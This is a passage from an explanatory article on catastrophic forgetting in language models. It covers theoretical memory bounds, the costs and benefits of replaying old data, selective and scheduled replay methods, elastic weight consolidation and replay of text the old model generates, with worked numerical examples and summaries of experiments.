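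Suppose a model has 1,000 distinguishable settings, and each task can rule out any collection of them. Storing the current setting takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Recording which settings remain acceptable takes close to 1,000 bits, about one per setting. The weights alone are therefore far too small to hold this record, and the gap grows quickly with the number of settings.

A learner can have perfect memory without storing every example. In a linear model that must fit its data exactly, each example gives one equation. With d weights, at most d of these equations can be independent, so the learner never needs to store more than roughly d² numbers, even after a billion examples. In the two-weight model, two independent equations determine both weights. But a language model has billions of weights, and d² numbers would be far more than any corpus contains.

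Knoblauch and colleagues use the theorem to explain why replay tends to beat methods that only restrict how the weights move. A buffer approximates the old data, so the learner can treat all the tasks as one pooled task. This works if weights that suit the pooled data also suit each task, which isn't always true. Suppose a model consists of one number, and a value is acceptable for a task if it is within 1.2 of that task's target. If one task's target is 0 and another's is 2, the values from 0.8 to 1.2 are acceptable for both. Minimizing the average squared error on equal amounts of data from each task gives 1, which is acceptable. If the first task has nine times as much data, the result is 0.2, which fails the second task. This is an argument for replaying tasks or categories equally, as the baseline of Prabhu and colleagues did, instead of in proportion to their data.

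### Memory that grows with the number of tasks

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, proved a stronger lower bound on memory for a learner that goes through k tasks in order. The learner can draw as many examples as it likes from the current task, but it keeps only a limited number of bits between tasks. At the end, it must label examples from every task with an error rate of at most ε. The tasks never conflict, because one rule from a known class fits them all perfectly.

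Two more quantities enter the bound. Each example takes b bits to write down, and d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is, and roughly d/ε examples are enough to learn one task. Chen and colleagues prove that for some classes any learner that goes through the tasks once needs on the order of

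k × d × b / ε

bits. Storing a full training set for every task would take about the same amount. In the worst case, then, a learner saves essentially nothing by learning the tasks one after another. The final rule takes only about d × b bits to write down, so with 100 tasks and a 1% error limit, the learner needs about 10,000 times as much memory as its answer.

A simplified version of their proof shows why the learner needs extra memory. In each of the first k tasks, the learner sees a short list of codes, all marked valid. In the final task, it sees a great many invalid codes of the same type as one of those lists. The correct rule then depends only on that list, because every code of any other type counts as valid. The learner can't tell in advance which list will matter, so it has to keep all of them. It could store the invalid codes instead, but the proof is set up so that this takes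 just as much memory.

A second pass makes this much easier, because the learner can find out from the first pass which list matters. Chen and colleagues give a general method that uses c passes. On each pass, the learner trains a simple predictor on a small sample that favors the examples its earlier predictors got wrong. At the end, the predictors vote on each label. The memory needed is about (k/ε)^(2/c) × d × b bits. For k/ε = 10,000, as in the example above, it shrinks like this:

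| Passes through the tasks | Memory, as a multiple of d × b |
|---|---|
| 1 (lower bound) | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 8 | 10 |
| 16 | about 3 |

The table leaves out constants and factors that grow with the number of passes, so the real savings would be smaller. The savings also depend on letting the learner combine several rules by vote. Extra passes help far less when the learner must end with a single rule from the original class, because it still needs roughly kdb/(c³ε) bits.

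A learner can make more than one pass only if the tasks come back. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could be routine for a robot or a self-driving car that often returns to similar places. A developer with a stored corpus can make as many passes as the computing budget allows. The theorem then bounds only the learner's own memory, which doesn't include the examples on disk. This is a theoretical reason to keep the data even when it is far too large to fit in the weights.

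### How much real tasks overlap

Chen and colleagues admit that worst-case bounds don't always predict what is possible in practice. Their bound depends on a class of rules in which each list is unrelated to the others. Real tasks usually have a good deal in common. For example, recognizing a cat and recognizing a dog both involve fur, eyes and edges.

The game experiments show some of this overlap. A single network trained on all three tasks at once did slightly better than three separate networks, which Rolnick and colleagues attributed to shared image processing and basic skills such as moving around. Pretrained networks show a similar effect. Prabhu and colleagues compared training the whole network with training only its last layer, which adjusts far fewer weights. On the landmark photographs, training only the last layer lowered accuracy by 23.7 percentage points for a network with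 ordinary pretraining and by 9.5 points for one also pretrained on a billion Instagram images. If the weights already contain most of what a new task requires, the learner needs to change less and protect less.

An even simpler system stores no examples. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues passed raw pixels through a random transformation, fixed before any data arrived, and trained a linear classifier on the result. This produced better representations than those deep networks learned online. The transformation can't forget, since it never changes. The result also casts doubt on many buffer experiments, because a network that learns worse features than a random transformation is a poor guide to how much memory a good learner would need.

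None of these experiments tested the theorem directly, which would require fixing the error rate, adding more and more tasks, and measuring how fast the smallest sufficient buffer grows. Prabhu and colleagues divided the landmark stream into as many as 200 steps without changing the ranking of the methods, but their learners could store everything. *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization* (2026) is a theoretical study that comes closer to typical data. It analyzes two linear regression tasks with random inputs and proves matching upper and lower bounds for one method, in which keeping more information about the first task lowers the error. Because it covers only two tasks, it can't show how the memory needed grows with the number of tasks.

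Some facts share hardly any structure. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help a model learn another's, so the memory needed to store such facts grows in proportion to their number. Replay buffers also work worst for these facts. A reservoir that keeps 1% of a web corpus has a 1% chance of holding the only page that gives the date of a particular lighthouse repair.

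## How much old data should a language model replay when it is trained further?

A developer who has stored the whole corpus can replay any of it, but a training step on old text takes as much compute as a step on new text. The developer therefore has to decide how to divide the steps between old and new text.

Suppose a company has a trained model and a trillion tokens of new text. It can train a new model from scratch on all the text, old and new, or continue training the existing model on the new text alone. Or it can continue with some old text in every batch, which means minimizing

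L(θ) = (1 − ρ) L_new(θ) + ρ L_old(θ)

where ρ is the replay fraction, the share of training that goes to old text. At the same batch size, getting through the new text then takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps. The table gives costs at DeepSeek's rate of about $360,000 per trillion tokens, for a model that has already trained on 14.8 trillion.

| Update with 1 trillion new tokens | Tokens trained on | Cost |
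|---|---|---|
| New text only | 1 trillion | $360,000 |
| 5% replay | 1.05 trillion | $380,000 |
| 25% replay | 1.33 trillion | $480,000 |
| 50% replay | 2 trillion | $720,000 |
| Retraining from scratch | 15.8 trillion | $5.7 million |

Even when old text makes up a quarter of the training data, the update takes about a twelfth as much computation as retraining. The advantage shrinks when the new corpora are as large as the old one. If five languages arrive one after another, with 100 billion tokens each, retraining from scratch at every arrival takes 1.5 trillion tokens in all, while continuing with 25% replay takes about 630 billion. A developer who can wait for all five and train once needs only 500 billion.

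### How replay holds the old loss down

The gradient formula for forgetting shows what a given replay fraction does. With replay, one small step changes the old loss by about

−η [(1 − ρ)(g_old · g_new) + ρ |g_old|²]

The first term is the transfer or interference from the new text. The second comes from the replayed text. It contains the squared length of the old gradient, which is never negative, so it always pushes the old loss down. The two effects cancel when

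ρ / (1 − ρ) = −(g_old · g_new) / |g_old|²

Suppose the gradient on the new data is three times as long as the gradient on the old data, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.1. Holding the old loss steady then takes a ratio of old to new data of 0.3, which is a replay fraction of 23%. If the cosine is −0.01, 3% is enough. Gradients in larger models tend to be closer to perpendicular, so a larger model may need less replay.

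The formula also shows why replay rarely prevents forgetting completely. When a model has just finished pretraining, its old gradient is near zero, so the second term has little effect. Replay starts to counter forgetting only after the old loss has risen a little and the old gradient has grown.

### Continuing compared with retraining

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), researchers raised the learning rate again when new data arrived, gradually lowered it during the update, and replayed some old text. Models trained this way matched models retrained from scratch on final loss and average benchmark scores. This was true even when a model with half a billion weights moved from English to German. At 10 billion weights, the researchers tested only a milder shift between two English corpora.

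Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, compared different amounts of replay. They trained models with 99 million to 5.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of English, then 100 billion of French, then 100 billion of German. They saved all the data already used in training to disk and drew 0%, 25% or 50% of each batch from it. For comparison, they trained models from scratch on all three languages at once.

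The largest models took three English tests, on everyday situations, physical common sense and medical research. Their average scores were:

| Training of the model with 5.7 billion weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch on all three languages | 76.0% |
| In sequence, no replay | 69.3% |
| In sequence, 25% replay | 75.6% |
| In sequence, 50% replay | 72.9% |

With 25% replay, the model nearly matched retraining. The model with 50% replay scored lower only because of the medical test, where it did worse than the model with no replay, so the drop may be a fluke.

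The loss figures are harder to interpret. Forgetting can be calculated directly from them as the change in English loss from right after the English stage to the end of training.

| Weights | No replay | 25% replay | 50% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 3.60 → 4.70 (+1.10) | 3.20 → 4.03 (+0.83) | 3.00 → 3.60 (+0.60) |
| 560 million | 3.30 → 4.20 (+0.90) | 2.90 → 3.53 (+0.63) | 2.55 → 3.12 (+0.57) |
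| 1.1 billion | 3.00 → 3.70 (+0.70) | 2.50 → 2.78 (+0.28) | 2.30 → 2.50 (+0.20) |
| 5.7 billion | 1.90 → 2.00 (+0.10) | 1.20 → 1.30 (+0.10) | 1.10 → 1.17 (+0.07) |

In the three smaller models, replay substantially reduced the rise in English loss during French training. In the largest, English loss rose by about 0.1 whatever the replay fraction. That model ended with a much lower English loss when it used replay, but almost all of the difference existed before French training began, when there was no earlier language to forget. The store also fills during the English stage, so replay then meant extra training on English. A third more training is unlikely to explain a loss of 1.20 instead of 1.90, so something else probably differed between the runs. The experiment supports replay for models of up to about a billion weights but provides less evidence about the largest one.

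Abbes and colleagues also asked whether the extra computing power would be better used on a larger model. Training with 50% replay doubles the computing power needed per new token, and so does doubling the number of weights. The average loss over the three languages was 2.29 for the model with 560 million weights and 50% replay, and 2.50 for the model with 1.1 billion weights and no replay. The smaller model also takes less computing power to run after training. The researchers conclude from curves fitted to all four sizes that the first 25% of replay is a better use of computing power than a larger model, but that going from 25% to 50% is a worse one.

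They added a second technique that costs almost nothing. Every 500 batches, the program compares the current weights with the weights 500 batches earlier and keeps only a tenth of the movement:

θ ← θ_earlier + 0.1 (θ_now − θ_earlier)

This is Reptile, a method from earlier work on learning how to learn. If one batch moves a weight up and the next moves it down, the movements cancel within the 500 batches. Movements in the same direction across many batches add up, and part of them survives. In theory, the procedure approximately minimizes the loss while favoring weights at which the gradients of different batches have positive dot products, the condition for transfer instead of interference. In most comparisons, the models learned each new language at least as well with Reptile, even though keeping only a tenth of the movement should slow learning. Together with 25% replay, Reptile raised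 the largest model's average accuracy from 75.6% to 76.8%, slightly above that of the model trained from scratch.

### Old data can improve learning of the new

The multilingual experiment gives mixed evidence on whether replaying old data to keep old skills hinders new learning, as it usually appears to. In the largest model, loss on French right after the French stage fell from 1.10 without replay to 0.90 with 25% replay and 0.70 with 50%. In the model with 1.1 billion weights, 25% replay made both French and German slightly worse. The runs with replay also took more steps, so they could have learned more for that reason alone.

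Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, removed that advantage by fixing the total length of training. Each model had 150 million weights and trained on 4 billion tokens, mostly ordinary web text. The new material was only 4 million tokens of mathematics, computer code or instruction following, repeated many times. In plain fine-tuning, the model trained on web text first and then only on the new material. With replay, the second stage also included web text, and the researchers shortened the first stage to compensate. They used fresh web text instead of repeating old pages, so this was distributional replay.

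To give plain fine-tuning a fair chance, they tuned its learning rate and the number of repetitions. They found that the model could see the new material 64 times before its loss on unseen examples began to rise. They then tested each model only on unseen text from the new domain.

Differences in loss are hard to judge, so Kotha and Liang converted them into amounts of data. They trained reference models on 4 million to 64 million tokens of new material and fitted a curve of loss against data. For any other training method, the curve shows how much new data the reference method would need to reach the same loss. The gain in data efficiency is the ratio of these amounts for two methods. A gain of 1.87 means that plain fine-tuning would need about 7.5 million tokens to match replay with 4 million.

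| New domain | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Mid-training, with some new data earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instruction following | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |

Mid-training puts the new material at the end of pretraining, under the same learning rate schedule, instead of in a separate stage. The learning rate stays high for most of the run and drops sharply over the last tenth. The last two columns show gains over mid-training without replay, which itself outperformed plain fine-tuning by a factor of 2.8 for instruction following, 6.4 for mathematics and 9.9 for code.

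The learning-rate schedule therefore mattered more than replay. For mathematics, lowering the rate only over the last tenth of training, rather than throughout, improved data efficiency 28-fold. A developer who fine-tunes a finished open-weight model starts from a poor point because the rate has already dropped. Kotha and Liang ask companies to also release the weights and optimizer state from before the final drop.

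The best replay fraction depended on the domain. Instruction following, which resembles ordinary web text, tolerated a lot of replay. Code tolerated less, since code had been filtered out of the web corpus. Replay helped most when the model had not been trained on any of the new material before the second stage. When three quarters of the code appeared during the first stage, replay in the second no longer helped. The benefit was similar in models up to about four times larger.

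### Tests on models with 8 billion weights

Few developers can change how a model was pretrained, so Kotha and Liang also fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on two kinds of data that are probably rare in its pretraining corpus.

On the first, a set of human demonstrations of web navigation, plain fine-tuning gave 32.9% accuracy. Mixing in general instruction data, which was probably similar to what the model had trained on in its previous stage, improved accuracy by up to 4.5%. This worked better than mixing in demonstrations from another web navigation dataset. Replay therefore seems to help more because it resembles the model's earlier training data than because it adds practice on related tasks.

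The second was Basque, which makes up about 0.035% of a large web crawl. The researchers trained the model on 200 million tokens of Basque and replayed text from SlimPajama, a public corpus, in place of Llama's unpublished one. Accuracy on a Basque test of commonsense reasoning rose by up to 2%, and a wide range of replay fractions gave some benefit.

These gains are modest compared with the figures of 1.87 and 2.06. The data-efficiency measure makes small improvements look large because loss falls slowly as data grows, so matching even a small drop takes a lot of extra data. Replay also made these runs longer. A replay fraction of 50% doubles the amount of training, which most developers can manage because fine-tuning datasets are small.

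### Why a model can learn more from less

One possible reason is overfitting. A model that trains only on a small dataset learns the data's chance quirks along with its general patterns. Replay keeps the model closer to what it learned from much more data.

Consider a model with one weight. Pretraining on plentiful data has set it to 1.0, and the right value for the new domain is 1.1. The new examples are few and noisy, so training on them alone gives 1.5, an error of 0.4. If the old and new losses have the same curvature and replayed old data makes up 50% of the training mix, the result is the average, 1.25, an error of 0.15. Replay at 80% gives exactly 1.1. With a million new examples, whose best fit is 1.1, training without replay gives the right value, and 50% replay gives 1.05. In this simple case, replay helps when new data is scarce and hurts when it is plentiful.

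Kotha and Liang built a larger version with 400 weights and found the same thing. With fewer new examples than weights, plain fine-tuning fitted the noise so closely that it did worse than guessing, and replay greatly reduced the error. But a penalty on large weights, the standard remedy for overfitting in such models, reduced the error even more. A similar penalty, called weight decay, hardly helped in their language models. It is therefore unclear whether replay is the best way to prevent overfitting or only the best one tried on language models so far.

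The other explanation is that replay helps the model through the first few steps of fine-tuning, when loss on the new material jumps before it falls. Replay makes the change of data less abrupt and also lengthens fine-tuning, which gives the model more time to recover. Kotha and Liang consider this explanation vague, partly because high learning rates make the jump larger but give a better final result.

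### Choosing which old examples to review

Random replay trains the model as much on knowledge it still has as on knowledge it is losing. Several methods try to improve on this by choosing which examples to replay.

In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model T5 on 15 text classification tasks in sequence, with a buffer of 300 examples, 2% of the data. They kept the examples with the highest average loss, a measure of how surprising each one was to the model, and compared this with keeping a random selection. Both buffers gave every task equal room.

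| Old examples per new example | Replay fraction | Random buffer | Surprising examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| 1 to 8 | 11% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| 1 to 16 | 6% | 66.6% | 68.4% |

Choosing surprising examples to replay added one or two percentage points of accuracy, while raising the replay fraction from 6% to 33% added six or seven. Choosing surprising examples helped slightly more when there was less replay, which is when a developer would want the help. Hazard and colleagues also made predictions with a slow-moving average of the weights, much as Reptile keeps only part of each change to the weights. Combining this average with surprising examples and the highest replay fraction brought accuracy to 76.1%, almost the same as the 76.3% from training on all the tasks together.

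When a model replays old data can matter, as well as which data it replays. Hickok (2025), in *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay*, trained image classifiers with little replay during each new task, then trained them on only old examples in a separate phase. This reached the same performance with up to 55% fewer replayed examples, but nobody has shown that it works for pretraining language models.

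*When to Review* proposes Spaced Repetition Training, which gives every example its own review schedule using SuperMemo-2, an algorithm from flashcard software. Each time an example comes up, the program converts the model's loss on it into a grade from 0 to 5. An example graded below 3 returns at the next step. If an example keeps getting a grade of 4, the gaps between its reviews grow from 1 step to 6, 15, 38 and 95. Old and new examples follow the same rule, and old ones make up at most 20% of each batch.

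The reported gains from scheduling replay are large. After a model with 1.1 billion weights trained on recent Wikipedia text, its accuracy on questions about older text fell from 54.3% to 11.7% without replay, to 25.2% with random replay at 20%, and to 49.0% with scheduled replay. In a model with 3 billion weights, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 77.6% to 38.8% without replay and to 6.8% with random replay, but only to 76.7% with scheduled replay.

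There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. The Wikipedia questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores 11.7% has probably stopped answering in the expected form, which is different from forgetting facts. The method also worked only at 20% replay, where accuracy on old text was 49.6%. Accuracy was 23.6% at 5% replay and 23.4% at 35%, and a real effect should fade more gradually. Each result on general benchmarks comes from one training run, and no other experiment here found random replay to be so much worse than none. The idea may still be right, but other researchers need to test it with repeated runs.

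### Letting old and new examples compete

The method in *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses how much old data to replay at each training step instead of using a set fraction. It draws twice as many examples as it needs, half old and half new, and trains on those with the highest scores. An old example's score is its current loss minus its loss before the update began, which measures how much the model has forgotten. A new example's score is its current loss minus its loss under a copy of the model already trained on the new material alone. This difference measures how much the model has left to learn.

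Suppose a German passage has a loss of 2.1 and the specialist's loss on it is 1.8, so it scores 0.3. The loss on an old mathematics page has risen from 1.0 to 1.2, so it scores 0.2. The loss on an old encyclopedia page is unchanged, so it scores zero. If there is room for two, the program trains on the German passage and the mathematics page.

The replay fraction starts at zero, because the model has forgotten nothing yet, and grows as the model begins to forget and has less left to learn from the new material. It reached 19% to 32% late in training, depending on the model and the subject. It averaged 24% in one run that adapted a model with 12 billion weights to German. The kinds of old text that the model forgot most without replay were replayed up to 2.1 times as often as they would have been in proportion to their share of the old data.

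The researchers tested models with 4 to 35 billion weights on German and on legal text. The table shows the German results for three of them. Fixed replay draws old examples at random. For the two largest models, the program replayed a sequence of batches selected using a smaller model.

| Model and method | Loss on German | Rise in loss on general text | Drop in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
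| Qwen3.5-9B, no replay | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fixed 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, on demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 points |
| Nemotron-30B, no replay | 1.812 | 0.437 | 5.0 points |
| Nemotron-30B, fixed 32% | 1.818 | 0.130 | 2.3 points |
| Nemotron-30B, on demand | 1.805 | 0.076 | 2.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, no replay | 1.777 | 0.483 | 9.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, fixed 32% | 1.753 | 0.027 | 4.4 points |
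| Qwen3.5-35B, on demand | 1.751 | 0.024 | 5.0 points |

Large models still forget a lot without protection against forgetting. A rise of 0.483 in loss cuts the typical probability of the right token by 38%. These models trained on about 12 billion tokens, or about a third of a token per weight for the largest. That is more than ten times the amount that produced mild forgetting in the Korean experiments with Pythia models of several billion weights. Replay removed most of the rise in loss, with little or no harm to how well the models learned German. The model with 35 billion weights even learned German better with replay than without, which fits the finding of Kotha and Liang at a much larger scale.

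The case for choosing examples on demand is weaker. All three models lost less benchmark accuracy with random replay at 32% than with on-demand selection, and the differences in German loss are tiny. Thede and colleagues ran each setting once and warn against reading much into small gaps. Their method did better where it could replay a model's own pretraining data. On legal text, the 12-billion-weight Nemotron model forgot 43% less than with 10% fixed replay and learned the new material equally well. The Qwen models had to replay a substitute corpus, and a rise in loss on that corpus is a less reliable sign that a model is losing its own skills, especially in reasoning.

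On-demand replay also takes more computation than it appears to. The comparison holds the number of trained tokens equal, but the program has to compute the loss on two candidates for every example it trains on. Computing a loss takes roughly a third of the work of a full training step, so scoring adds about two thirds to the computation. Training the specialist takes another complete run. With the same computing power, a developer could try two or three fixed replay fractions and keep the best. Selecting the batches with a smaller model avoids most of the extra computation, and the results for the two largest models suggest that this works.

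### What replay can't replace

All of these methods start from a finished model. Retraining from scratch also makes it possible to show the model the new material early, spread thinly through pretraining. In Kotha and Liang's results, replay alone improved data efficiency for instruction following by a factor of 2.06, and moving some of the new data earlier as well raised that factor to 4.80 (last column). For code, early data added nothing.

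Researchers have also compared replay with including the fine-tuning data in pretraining, using 300 million tokens of symbolic music, a written notation that hardly resembles web text. They pretrained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens. Some models trained on general text plus a small share of music, repeated many times, while others trained only on general text. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the music, with 0%, 10% or 20% replay. Replaying 10% helped the models pretrained only on general text, but they still ended well behind the models that had music in pretraining and used no replay. More replay slowed overfitting but did not close the gap.

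The likely reason is that a small dataset is much safer to repeat when it is mixed with general text. When music made up 5% of the pretraining mix, the model trained on it 33 times and still overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model pretrained without it. Early exposure also reduced forgetting, because a model already trained on some music needs to change less during fine-tuning.

Early exposure to the new material lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text. When there were only 3 million to 30 million tokens of new material, long pretraining repeated them too often, and the benefit shrank or reversed. Improvements this small would rarely justify retraining a model like DeepSeek's for $5.7 million when an update with 25% replay costs $480,000. If the developer is going to pretrain a new model anyway,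 adding the new material to its corpus costs almost nothing, and replay can keep the current model up to date until the new one is ready.

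## Can a model keep its knowledge without the old data?

Replay requires old training data, which many people who train a model further don't have. Meta never published the corpus behind Llama, and a robot may have to discard its video soon after recording it. These developers still have the old model and can use it in place of the data. They can keep its most important weights fixed, replay text that the model generates, train it on answers close to its own, or limit the new learning to a small part of the network.

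### Holding important weights still

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation. After training on task A, the program saves the weights θ_A and estimates how much each one matters to the task. While training on task B, it then minimizes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

The extra term pulls each weight back toward its old value, like a spring. F_i sets the stiffness of the spring on weight i, and λ scales the strength of all the springs together. F_i is the squared slope of the log-probability of the model's output with respect to weight i, averaged over the old data. Near a low point of the old loss, F_i equals the curvature of that loss along the weight, so the extra term estimates how much the old loss would rise as the weights move.

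In one test, a network learned ten Atari games in turn, returning to each several times. Each game added at most 1 point to the total score, for playing at human level. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1 because the network forgot how to play each game when it moved to the next. With the penalty, it learned to play several games, though it scored lower than ten separate networks. The network also kept a short replay buffer for each game, so the test still used some old data.

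In the two-weight model from earlier, the penalty works perfectly when the model trains on A first and fails when it trains on B first. After training on A, the weights are (1, 0). A's loss depends only on w₁, so F is 2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. Training on B then minimizes (w₁ + w₂)² + λ(w₁ − 1)², and the minimum, (1, −1), fits both examples.

If training starts with B, the untrained weights (0, 0) already fit it. B's loss has a curvature of 2 along each weight, so training on A with the penalty minimizes (w₁ − 1)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²). With λ = 1, the weights end at (0.5, 0), where the model predicts 0.5 for both examples. A smaller λ makes the model forget more of B, a larger one makes it learn less of A, and no value leads to (1, −1), which fits both. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount would leave B's prediction unchanged, but a penalty with one number per weight discourages both changes.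 Recording how each pair of weights jointly affects B's loss would solve this, but it would take d² numbers for d weights, or 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion weights.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related problem in a network trained on a single game. They added random noise to combinations of weights that, according to F, should not affect the output. The noise lowered the score as much as the weight changes that the penalty allows. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

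The method also needs the old data once, to compute F. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) found that a small sample is enough. After learning five image tasks in sequence, a network averaged 69.5% accuracy without the penalty, 84.9% when F came from all the old images, and 84.6% when it came from 500 images per task. A developer who is about to delete a dataset can therefore compute F first, but someone who downloads a finished model without its training data can't. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025), which trained Google's Gemma 2 further, estimated F from a set of academic exam questions instead. That should protect the weights that matter for such questions, but not necessarily those that matter for anything else.

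Rare facts get little protection even when all the old data is available, because F averages squared gradients over all pages. Suppose one weight matters only to the date of the lighthouse repair, with a squared gradient of 100 on that page and zero on every other. Another weight has a squared gradient of 1 on every page. In a corpus of a million pages, the first weight gets an F of 0.0001 and the second gets 1, so the first can change almost freely.

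Weight penalties also fail when a network has to tell old and new material apart. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, trained networks on handwritten digits, two digits at a time. When the network was given the pair an image came from, the penalty raised accuracy from 87.2% to 98.6%. Without that information, the penalty raised accuracy only from 59.2% to 64.0% when the network had to classify a digit as the first or second of its pair, and it failed completely when the network had to name the digit. Holding weights still doesn't teach a network to tell a 2 from a 9 if it never sees them together. Only replay methods, including ones in which a second network generated the old images, did well on the two harder versions.

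### Replaying text that the old model wrote

A weight penalty is an indirect way to keep a model's predictions the same. A language model can do this more directly, because it can write text like the text it trained on. *Forgetting in Language Models* gives the objective as

L = L_new + λ · KL(old, new)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At each position in a text,

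KL(old, new) = Σ_t p_old(t) log( p_old(t) / p_new(t) )

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The old model is a frozen copy saved before the new training, and it writes the texts on which the program compares the two.

On average, this amounts to ordinary training on text that the old model wrote. The divergence is the average of log p_old(x) − log p_new(x) over whole texts x from the old model. The new weights affect only the second term, so training can lower the divergence only by raising the average of log p_new(x), which is the same as lowering the ordinary loss.

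The divergence is less noisy, however. Suppose both models give the word "port" a probability of 0.7 at some position. The divergence then has a gradient of zero on that word's score. Ordinary training uses only the word that the old model happened to write, so the gradient is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 if that word was "port" and 0.7 if it was another word. These cases happen 70% and 30% of the time, so the gradients average out to zero, but each batch still moves the weights.

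In the experiment with four tasks on three-digit numbers, described earlier, ordinary training wiped out the model's accuracy on each task as it learned later ones. Replaying examples from the frozen copy preserved all of that accuracy. The researchers then moved to real text, pretraining a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages and fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. They stopped fine-tuning when its loss on unseen mathematics began to rise.

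With plain fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot much of the general text. Adding the divergence penalty reduced forgetting the most, and the model's own text worked as well as the real pretraining pages. Ordinary training on the replayed text did only slightly worse.

The researchers also tried LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. It learned less mathematics than plain fine-tuning and forgot more. The forgetting contradicts the usual view, from a 2024 study, that LoRA learns less and forgets less. Even with the original weights frozen, the model's predictions can change because the added matrices affect every input. But how much LoRA forgets probably depends on the setup. The mathematics experiment used a single run per method at one low learning rate, and LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in an experiment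 described below.

Chat models are harder to sample from. Their last training stages usually teach them to produce only replies, so they may be unable to write a user's question, and no list of questions would cover everything they know. But when the researchers gave a billion-weight chat version of Llama only the marker that opens a text, it produced pages like those in a pretraining corpus, including the start of a clinical trial report, an article on Cinderella and a Python program.

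They then fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and tested it on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Plain fine-tuning lowered these scores. The divergence penalty prevented almost all of the loss, whether the replayed text came from Llama itself or from the public corpus of another model, OLMo 3. But ordinary training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay. This is probably because the ordinary loss makes the model learn the new corpus, while the divergence only keeps its predictions on that corpus from changing. The divergence is therefore probably the better choice for adapting an open-weight model with a substitute corpus. The replayed pages did not resemble conversations, so the test does not show whether the model also kept its way of answering users.

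Replay also reduces the forgetting caused by a high learning rate. Without it, a developer has to accept more forgetting or use a low rate, which takes many more steps. The researchers pretrained small models on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. With replayed text in each batch, models trained at a high rate reached that loss much sooner and avoided most of the forgetting that a high rate otherwise causes.

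### When the model has no room left

The same experiments show a limit that replay can't remove. The researchers pretrained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight. At a few bits per weight, the model can hold only two or three megabytes. When they fine-tuned it on Spanish with the divergence penalty, a strong penalty preserved its English but kept it from improving its Spanish, while a weak one let its Spanish improve but made its English worse. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish under the same penalty without getting worse at English.

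A small model trained from the start on English and Spanish mixed together also couldn't reach a low loss on both, so learning in sequence wasn't the cause. A developer with the whole corpus on disk would hit the same limit and need a larger model.

To compare models of different sizes, the researchers expressed forgetting as lost pretraining. A score of 90% means that after fine-tuning, the model predicts general text as well as if it had pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. Replay reduced this loss far more than increasing model size did, but larger models still forgot less even with replay. The small models that companies train for very long are most at risk, and they are also the most likely to run on a phone. However, the researchers inferred how full a model was from its size and training rather than measuring it. Most of their models had under 50 million weights and learned only one new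 task.

### What the old model seldom writes

The text a model generates covers common material well but rare material badly. By default, the researchers made each replay batch a quarter the size of the batch of new text, so a pass through 10 million new tokens comes with about 2.5 million tokens of replay, or 2,500 pages of 1,000 tokens. If the old model writes about the lighthouse repair on one page in a million, the replay has a 0.25% chance of including it. Average loss and benchmark scores would barely change if the model forgot the date of the repair.

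Facts that never appear in the replay may still get some protection. Palit and colleagues found that the sudden collapse of old facts came from a shift shared by all facts of the same kind, such as home towns. Such a shift would change the predictions on any biography the old model writes, so the penalty should oppose it. The penalty should do much less to prevent the slow damage to individual facts. This is a prediction from the two sets of results, and an experiment could test it by counting the rare facts that survive.

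With the standard design, replay from the old model also can't bring back what that model has already lost. Zhou, Yeung and Schapiro (2023), in *Self-recovery of memory via generative replay*, took networks that had learned five pairs of digits and trained them only on images and labels they generated themselves. In the standard design, accuracy changed by 0.00 points because the network's predictions already matched the labels it had produced. Zhou and colleagues then built a network that generates an image and its label together and classifies the image again. The new classification can differ from the generated label, and training on the differences raised accuracy by 24 points when the network had to name the digit.

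Errors can also build up over repeated updates, because each update uses a frozen copy of the previous model as its reference. If a model lost 1% of its remaining rare facts in each update, it would lose about 40% of them after 50 updates.

### Training on the model's own answers

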